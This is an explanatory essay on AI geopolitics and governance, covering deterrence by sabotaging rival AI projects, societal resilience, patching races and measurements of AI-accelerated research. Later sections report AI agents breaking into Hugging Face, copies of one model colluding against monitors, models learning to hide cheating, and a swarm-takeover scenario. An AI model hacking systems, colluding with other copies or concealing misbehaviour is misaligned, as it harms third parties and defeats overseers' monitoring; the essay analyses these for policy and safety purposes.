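Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 equally. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking everything but would lose 10 in the war either way, so fighting is worth 40 to each on average. Both would rather keep their 50. But if the leader builds superintelligence, it can take everything, and the laggard will be too weak to resist. The laggard should therefore hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that the leader will go on sharing equally. The less the laggard would lose by acting, the more confident it needs to be, so if it could stop the project by sabotage at a loss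 of only 5, the threshold would rise to 90%.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney looks for a promise that a leader could not break. The United States might build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to train a replacement without the same restriction. Delaney suspects the United States would be reluctant to limit itself this much, and China would also need a way to verify the restriction. Even a perfect promise would cover only deliberate abuse, so the laggard would still be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI.

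A laggard also has good reasons to wait. Fearon, who doubts that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. A laggard with the same protection would gain little from a war now, though low-level sabotage might still be tempting. Mueller adds that China may be content to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case destroying their work would be counterproductive.

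A state leading in AI might attack too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using this danger as a deterrent. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), fear of sabotage would keep states from bidding for AI dominance. They named it after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking one another.

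Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this form of deterrence already exists between the AI superpowers. A state has a motive to interfere with a rival's project because its own survival would be threatened if the rival either succeeded or lost control. It also has the means, because large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. To create this deterrence, states would only need to recognise how vulnerable they all were, and would not need a treaty.

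The claim that MAIM is already the default is stronger than the evidence for it. Hendrycks and colleagues show that sabotage is feasible and that states might want to use it, but not that any government has held back an AI project for fear of sabotage. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three authors wrote more cautiously that they expect MAIM to become the default, and urged the United States to announce that destabilising projects would provoke retaliation.

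*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities. It argues that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Their proposals for keeping MAIM stable are meant to make an attack less likely to start by mistake or to grow into a war:

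- Rivals should make the steps of the ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- They should improve their ability to disrupt projects by cyberattack, so that they need not use missiles.
- They should build large data centres far from cities.
- They should agree not to fortify those data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable.
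- They should allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

Their measures against chip smuggling would also help by keeping reckless regimes out of the standoff. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time while states develop better verification.

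For the threat to deter, a state has to meet four conditions:

1. It can see what the rival's project is doing.
2. It recognises the dangerous point while there is still time to act.
3. It can disable the project.
4. It can do so without provoking retaliation that would make the attack a mistake.

Barnett and Scher likewise think stability would require each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage the other.

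### Could a rival see the danger coming?

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not which model is being trained there. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability could leave states unprepared. A rival would also have to find out about models that companies use only internally.

Delaney is more optimistic, because AI progress has been fairly steady and American companies probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. But knowing that a model exists is easier than predicting how it will affect the balance of power. Delaney also notes that influential people in China tend to be more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might therefore have the right information but miss its significance.

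Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies, because weaker security lets rivals see what the companies are doing. But weaker security also lets rivals steal the weights. A government that wants to contain China's AI has to close the gaps that MAIM leaves open, unless inspections can replace spying.

Recognising when a project has become dangerous is harder still. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research. But companies are automating their research gradually, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to estimate how much AI had accelerated the company's work. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement with less access, and its government would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power based on that judgement. A developer could also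 exploit the lack of a clear line by expanding in small steps, none of which seemed large enough to justify an attack.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr doubts there will be a single moment of danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Many of its advantages would take years to appear, because scientists have to check discoveries and factories have to make the products. If he is right, a state would have less reason to attack a rival's project and no obvious moment to do it.

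At the other extreme, David Abecassis argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. MAIM is therefore most plausible if the transition takes between several months and a few years, which is long enough for a rival to notice but short enough for the leader to gain a decisive advantage.

Any plan to stop AI at a certain point by force faces this difficulty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a treaty whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Such plans assume, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out, that someone can detect a certain level of progress and intervene early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. A treaty could at least define the forbidden activity in advance, for example as training above a given amount of compute, whereas MAIM leaves each state to decide when a rival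 has gone too far.

### Could it stop the project without starting a war?

Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Interrupting one large training run would take much less. Today such a run needs a huge number of chips, mostly in a few places, and replacing them could take many months. But a developer with copies of its weights and code could resume at another site, and a country that expected an attack would have reason to spread out its chips. An attack is therefore more likely to delay a project than to end it. Delaney counts attacks as successful if they set American AI back by at least six months.

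RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues also object that a threat to disable a project may fail to deter a state that would lose the project anyway by giving in. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, stopping voluntarily is worth nothing, and a failed attempt loses equipment worth 5. The state should try if its chance of success is above about 5%. If a failed attempt lost 50, the state would need a 33% chance. To deter a determined rival, an attacker may therefore have to threaten much more than the AI project, which makes a wider war more likely.

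The target will want to deter the attack. Mueller points out that threatening to respond in kind would not deter a state that was losing the race, because it would gladly lose its own AI programme to destroy its rival's better one. The leader would have to threaten something worse. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody can know how much sabotage either would tolerate before using them. An attacker might avoid retaliation by hiding its role, but attacks small enough to hide are likely to do less damage.

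Better defences could make deterrence less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by philosophers, favours deterrence over a race but warns that AI projects might become very hard to hack or sabotage covertly. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would put both sides under time pressure. During the Cold War, each side could survive a first strike and still retaliate, so neither gained much by going first and both could wait. Under MAIM, waiting could be fatal, because a rival that reached superintelligence might be able to block any later attack. Each side would watch the other for ambiguous signs and might act on a false alarm. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues called this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He would prefer the two countries to promise not to attack each other's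 AI and to make themselves harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) share that second aim in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step, with China as the attacker. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China will attack effectively enough to cause a six-month delay, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. His figures also imply a 17% chance, about two-thirds as high, that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Deterrence is supposed to prevent this outcome, though it need not mean nuclear war.

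### The reply from MAIM's supporters

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could then lead to a badly judged attack. MAIM's proposals for inspections, communication and gradual escalation are meant to reduce that risk. On this view, MAIM should be compared with a race in which states have the same fears and fewer ways to manage them.

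They argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. If talks failed to settle what was unacceptable, a minor act of sabotage could serve as a warning. The comparison is limited, because an attacker knows when it has blacked out a country, whereas a company that trains a slightly better model may not know that it has alarmed a foreign government.

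Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If it were faster, inspections could support an earlier red line. They also say critics rely too much on the comparison with MAD. MAIM is a threat to disrupt a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on retaliation, and it can deter even if the target never learns who was responsible. This answers the worry about attribution, but not the worry about what the target does next, since a government that cannot identify its attacker might blame the wrong country.

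They answer Rehman's objection by arguing that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat would push that state towards safer research methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it refused inspections and continued despite repeated sabotage, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original one, which was that fear of sabotage would produce a stalemate. It also means MAIM could involve a good deal of actual sabotage.

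Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that sabotage could help enforce a pause. States will hesitate to accept one without some way to detect and stop cheating, and the ability to disable a secret project would provide part of that. Sabotage would then be a last resort against a clear violation, which is easier to justify than attacking a project that broke no rule.

The reply is persuasive if leaders already believe that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. If they don't, publicising the threat might help convince them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence. Leaders might act on such hype even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive.

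### Two nuclear precedents

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Some people in the West wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. But President Truman's government rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper, argued that atomic bombing alone would probably not force a Soviet surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Eisenhower's government also rejected preventive war in the mid-1950s. In the early 1960s, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

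Fear of a rival's future strength, even combined with a large military advantage, was therefore not enough to start a war. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, since an attacker today would face a country that already has nuclear weapons. But American leaders in 1950 did not expect one Soviet bomb to end their country's independence, whereas Chinese or American leaders might expect a rival's superintelligence to end theirs. American leaders in 1950 also had no cheap and deniable alternative to bombing.

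Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It shows that states will sabotage a rival's strategic technology, and that they can sometimes do so without starting a war. But Iran replaced the machines and went on to enrich more uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's programme. The comparison is fair, but the campaign also shows that sabotage may delay a determined state without deterring it.

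| | Iran's nuclear programme | A frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work happens | A few specialised plants | Large data centres, with a growing ability to link smaller ones |
| What could survive an attack | Knowledge, hidden equipment and material | Knowledge, remaining chips and exact copies of the model |
| Signs of danger | The level of enrichment and, later, a test explosion | No agreed measure and no single test |
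| How the target could respond | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons, if the target is the United States or China |

Chips are the closest equivalent to centrifuges, because they are scarce and slow to replace. But a developer that loses a data centre can load a saved copy of its model onto other chips, whereas lost enriched uranium has to be produced again. It matters just as much that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test, from which every government can learn that a rival has the bomb. An AI laboratory might pass the critical point without knowing it.

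### Has any state adopted this policy?

No government is publicly known to have adopted MAIM or a policy of attacking rivals' AI projects. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in those terms. American officials assumed their country was ahead and would stay ahead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Secret plans may exist, since military and intelligence agencies routinely prepare cyberattacks on rivals' infrastructure, but such plans can't deter a rival that doesn't suspect them.

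The idea of attacking a rival's AI projects has become more respectable in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes for the think tank CNAS, urges the US government to study how it could prevent China from reaching AGI first. The options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China reaches AGI. Stokes acknowledges that strikes could lead to a general war. The arms analyst William Hartung replied that bombing data centres over what China might later do with them would be reckless. The report came out in August, three months after the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and improved the prospects for diplomacy.

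States may also attack data centres for reasons other than stopping an AI project, as Iran did in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. In a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might likewise attack the other's data centres to weaken its economy or armed forces, even if neither had started the war to stop an AI project.

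## Can society adapt to advanced AI instead of restricting it?

A government that can neither stop a rival's AI projects nor keep dangerous models from spreading will have to live with both. Supporters of accommodation want to prepare for this by strengthening defences against criminals and terrorists who have capable AI. They would also reassure a rival state that has capable AI and make their own country hard to disable, so that neither side feels it must strike first.

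### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for domestic adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and with people in control.

Their argument depends on the difference between capability and diffusion. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, and organisations then have to adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. A sudden advance in the laboratory does little to speed up the later stages. Electric power barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little from it until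 they redesigned their factories around production lines.

Safety concerns slow diffusion further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals that have seen such failures will be slow to trust the next tool. Even where mistakes matter less, people may use AI for only a small part of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

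Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people working with AI tools will match AI working alone at most tasks that matter. As tests of this view, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments in which an AI persuades people to give to charity would not test the persuasion prediction, since people often give voluntarily.

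*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first, as those of earlier technologies did, and still depart from that pattern later. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged a gap between the economic argument and the safety argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, without retraining staff or satisfying a regulator. Slow diffusion therefore protects jobs better than it protects computer networks. Safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

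### Why prefer resilience to restriction?

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, because nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a country that relied on that barrier has little else to protect it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, because the main techniques are widely known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. That claim is too strong for new frontier models, which still need huge numbers of scarce chips, but fair for capabilities that open-weight models already have.

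They would put most defences where attackers try to do harm, rather than in the model. A request for a persuasive email does not reveal whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so email filters and secure browsers offer better protection than training a model to refuse. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls.

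The history of computer security gives some support to the case for adaptation. When the first internet worms spread, teenagers could bring down leading websites. Companies responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Attackers and defenders have also long had free access to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person could match, and they became a standard tool of defence.

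Resilience, however, depends on many institutions doing unglamorous work before a crisis. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 estimate that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed, perhaps because voters reward politicians more for disaster relief than for preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that restrictions are tempting partly because a president can impose them on a few companies without waiting for Congress. They would rather repair ordinary government processes, but that may take longer than building the next few generations of AI.

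Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass objects to releasing a technology and correcting its harms afterwards. He says this treats society like software to be patched, when institutions are easier to break than to rebuild. He would put the burden of proof on the innovator. He accepts that nobody can simply halt the change, but wants it slow enough for laws and customs to adjust. His argument gives supporters of adaptation a reason to favour pacing too.

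### What the events of 2026 changed

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. These concessions are substantial because in 2025 they had argued that risks came mainly from deployment, which made the speed of AI research seem much less important.

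They now think AI might soon give attackers the advantage in cyberspace, and that this possibility justifies urgent action. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in AI control, which means limiting what an agent can do and monitoring what it does, even if its objectives are wrong. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that more capable agents will require better ones.

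They maintain that the incidents otherwise fit their view, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. According to Constantin's *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026), security researchers called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack. This is evidence that AI can help defenders, but the monitoring did not keep the agents out. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

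### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would go beyond repairing existing defences. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he proposed speeding up the development of technologies that protect people. He called this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

| Threat | Technologies to speed up |
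|---|---|
| Disease | Better ventilation, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, early detection in waste water, faster vaccines |
| Hacking | Secure hardware, mathematical proofs that code does what it should |
| Deception | Fact-checking by users with differing views, prediction markets |
| Physical attack or disaster | Infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail |

Buterin thinks that whether defence wins depends partly on what people choose to build. He also thinks markets produce too little protection because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Defensive technology also avoids some of the political dangers of restriction. Clean indoor air protects people from a pathogen regardless of who made it, so no authority has to decide who can be trusted with biology or AI.

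The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also delays defences, since fitting new ventilation in schools and offices takes years. Buterin recognised in a January 2025 follow-up that defences might not be ready in time. He suggested stronger liability rules and, if those proved insufficient, the ability to impose a form of pause by cutting the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

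### Can defenders patch their software in time?

Software vulnerabilities show how little time society may have to adapt. When a frontier model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, defenders have to find those flaws in their own systems, write patches and install them before attackers get a similar model. If, for illustration, attackers get one after 90 days and defenders need 35 days to find the flaws and write patches, 55 days remain for installation. If organisations install half of the outstanding patches every 55 days, half the systems will still be vulnerable when the attacks begin.

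| Change to the example | Systems still vulnerable when attackers get the model |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Patches are ready in 7 days instead of 35 | 35% |
| Organisations install patches twice as fast | 25% |
| Both improvements | 12% |
| Attackers get the model after 180 days instead of 90 | 16% |

Doubling the time attackers must wait helps more than either of the defenders' improvements alone. This is the best reason to combine accommodation with restricted release, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos.

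The installation rate in the example is realistic for the recent past. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and about 8% were still open after a year. Attackers were faster, taking an average of five days after a patch's release to exploit a flaw in 2023, down from 32 in 2021 and 2022, according to the security company Mandiant. Both measurements predate the models of 2026, which can speed up both patching and exploitation.

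Mandiant's figure shows a weakness in the 90-day calculation. Once a patch is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. At the rate in the example, only about 6% of systems would have the patch after five days. Writing patches faster does little for organisations that are slow to install them, and an attacker who can work out an attack from a published patch does not need the newest model.

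More recent evidence is less exact. TechCentral reported in May 2026 that bank staff were working to fix scores of weaknesses after a new model proved much better at finding them. Isaac Evans, who heads the software security firm Semgrep, called the model a real advance but thought the alarm went beyond what was known about its practical effects. Ellis (2026) is more worried. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, he argues that attackers can automate the whole job while defenders wait for budgets and approval, and describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the software that depends on it.

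Joshua Saxe, who used to lead Meta's work on AI security, explains in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has so far favoured defenders because it lets them fix bugs in bulk and watch networks more closely than people can. But he expects states to turn open-weight models into powerful cyber weapons. In the long run defenders have an advantage, because developers can search their code for flaws before they release it. The danger is greatest in the meantime, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot afford much security. Some old machines will never get a patch, and their owners will have to replace them or disconnect them from the network.

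### Living with a rival's AI

The international form of accommodation tries to make a rival's progress less frightening. Mazarr, the RAND analyst who criticised MAIM, calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and avoid using new capabilities to subjugate others.
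- **Intelligence.** Each would watch the other's progress closely, and learn to trace attacks and spot AI systems that had escaped control.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and using AI, so that it did not fall far enough behind to become desperate.
- **Resilience.** It would disperse and protect its data centres, strengthen its infrastructure, and train people to keep essential services running in a crisis.

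Mazarr considers resilience the most important part, because it could play the role that secure retaliation played in the Cold War. A country that could still respond after an AI-assisted attack would have less reason to fear a rival's lead.

In the earlier example of the commitment problem, a laggard that could fight now for an expected 40 out of 100 needed to be at least 80% confident that the leader would go on sharing equally. If resilience let the laggard keep 20 against a hostile leader, instead of nothing, it would need to be only about 67% confident. If it could keep 40, it would have no reason to fight.

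Sharing the benefits of AI could have a similar effect, though Mazarr does not propose it. A promise of future income would do little to reassure the laggard, since the leader could stop paying once it was strong enough. Medicines, trained models or data centres on the laggard's own territory would be harder to take back. But containment is meant to deny a rival these same things, and a model that cures diseases might also help to design weapons. A leader could start with narrow medical systems, which would be safer to give away but would protect the laggard less.

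Mazarr's measures also conflict with each other and with some of the other strategies. A rival may see continued investment as racing, even if it comes with promises of restraint. Hiding and dispersing data centres would help them survive an attack but make it harder for inspectors to verify a pause. The plan also relies on Mazarr's expectation of gradual progress. If one side came to expect a sudden leap, a promise of restraint would probably not reassure it.

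### When attack is cheaper than defence

An engineered pandemic is the hardest case for domestic resilience, because a small group might make one pathogen while every country has to defend itself. But even if an attack costs little, a terrorist still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text, and defenders can intervene at each step. Defenders can also spend far more than attackers. At $2 per person a year, a country of 100 million people would spend $200 million a year on preparation.

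Suppose an attacker has to get past three independent checks, each of which stops 90% of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so ten attempts a year would give about a 1% yearly chance of a successful attack. If AI led to 100 attempts a year, the chance would rise to about 10%. If it also helped attackers enough that each check stopped only 70%, the chance would exceed 90%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that biological information is already online and that the same checks protect against terrorists whether or not they use AI. That is a good reason to build the checks, but not to make the strongest models freely available before the checks work. Vaccines and clean air would limit the damage from an attack that got through, and restrictions would reduce the number of capable attackers in the meantime.

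### If the AI itself is the attacker

Resilience depends on people still being able to repair the damage. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks they might not be. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, reprinted in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he warns that a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. The swarm could combine hacking with persuasion, robots and new weapons, and might be harder to shut down than it sounds. If developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50%.

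Defenders would also depend on AI. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so if a company uses copies of one model to guard against other copies, they could work together. Using different models and simpler monitoring programs would reduce this danger, though a sufficiently capable attacker might still deceive them.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defences against human attackers also work against AI, and that organisations rarely give a system much power until it has proved reliable in less important work. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the remedies are less sweeping than people who predict catastrophe think. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Christiano partly about warning signs. They are encouraged that clumsy agents get caught early. Christiano points out that models penalised for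 cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so a fall in reported incidents could mean that agents behave better or that they hide bad behaviour better.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework for adaptation holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He expects people to keep doing the parts of research that are hard to specify, which would give them regular chances to notice and correct mistakes. In a September 2026 note, he warned that a closed loop of AI systems improving one another could remove those chances, and called such a loop a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Companies are automating their research gradually, so a regulator would need to decide how much human involvement is enough. It could, for example, require that people who understand the results approve each new training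 run.

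## How does faster AI progress change the choice between these positions?

Laws, inspections and software repairs all take time, so the choice between the positions depends partly on how much AI improves while people prepare. METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's research, publishes the best-known measure of that pace, the 50% time horizon. A model's horizon is how long a human programmer takes to do the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

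### How fast are models improving?

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

On these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, then about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the more recent doubling time could be anywhere from two to nearly five months. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the limit of its abilities. Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what the tasks can measure, according to Faster, Please's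 *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to work that has to be right most of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

### What a slow law would face

Suppose the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, and Congress takes two years to pass a law. That length would double six times, so the law would apply to systems that can handle tasks 64 times as long as those possible when drafting began. If the limit was 16 hours at the start, it would be about six months of full-time work by the time the law passed. This is an extrapolation, and the result is very sensitive to the doubling time.

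| Task length doubles every | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that politics moves much more slowly than AI, and he thought governments' first serious measures were at least a year behind the technology. But he defended the delay in 2023 and 2024, arguing that nobody knew then exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks.

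A legislature can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who may act and on what evidence, and leaving the technical limits to an agency that can change them quickly. This gives the agency more discretion, which critics such as Le Pogam fear.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at the point when the company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unpublished version of that assessment, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk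 but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had written a day earlier that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. Relying on forecasts makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that produced it. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But it has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them.

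METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would accept any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Part of the acceleration may therefore reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

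Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even a doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply that AI makes individual researchers far more than twice as fast. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If their labour and that compute matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times as much labour, because discovery grows with the square root of labour.

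Cotra raises the figure to about ten because each new discovery takes more work than the last. Anthropic employees gave a similar answer, about 12, in informal polls that METR considers very weak evidence. If better models keep making researchers faster, Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year.

Other evidence points to a slower pace. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI completes tasks in their own research. From this data, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If task length doubled every four months, AI would close a 33-fold gap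 in only about 20 months. But Naam finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecast, so the gap has been growing.

METR has also compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two were GPT-5.5, which improved the result by about 1%, and Opus 4.8, which improved it by about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Contributors had already made the program very efficient, and the models were older than those METR later studied at Anthropic. Still, if these agents could soon run a laboratory alone, they should have done better.

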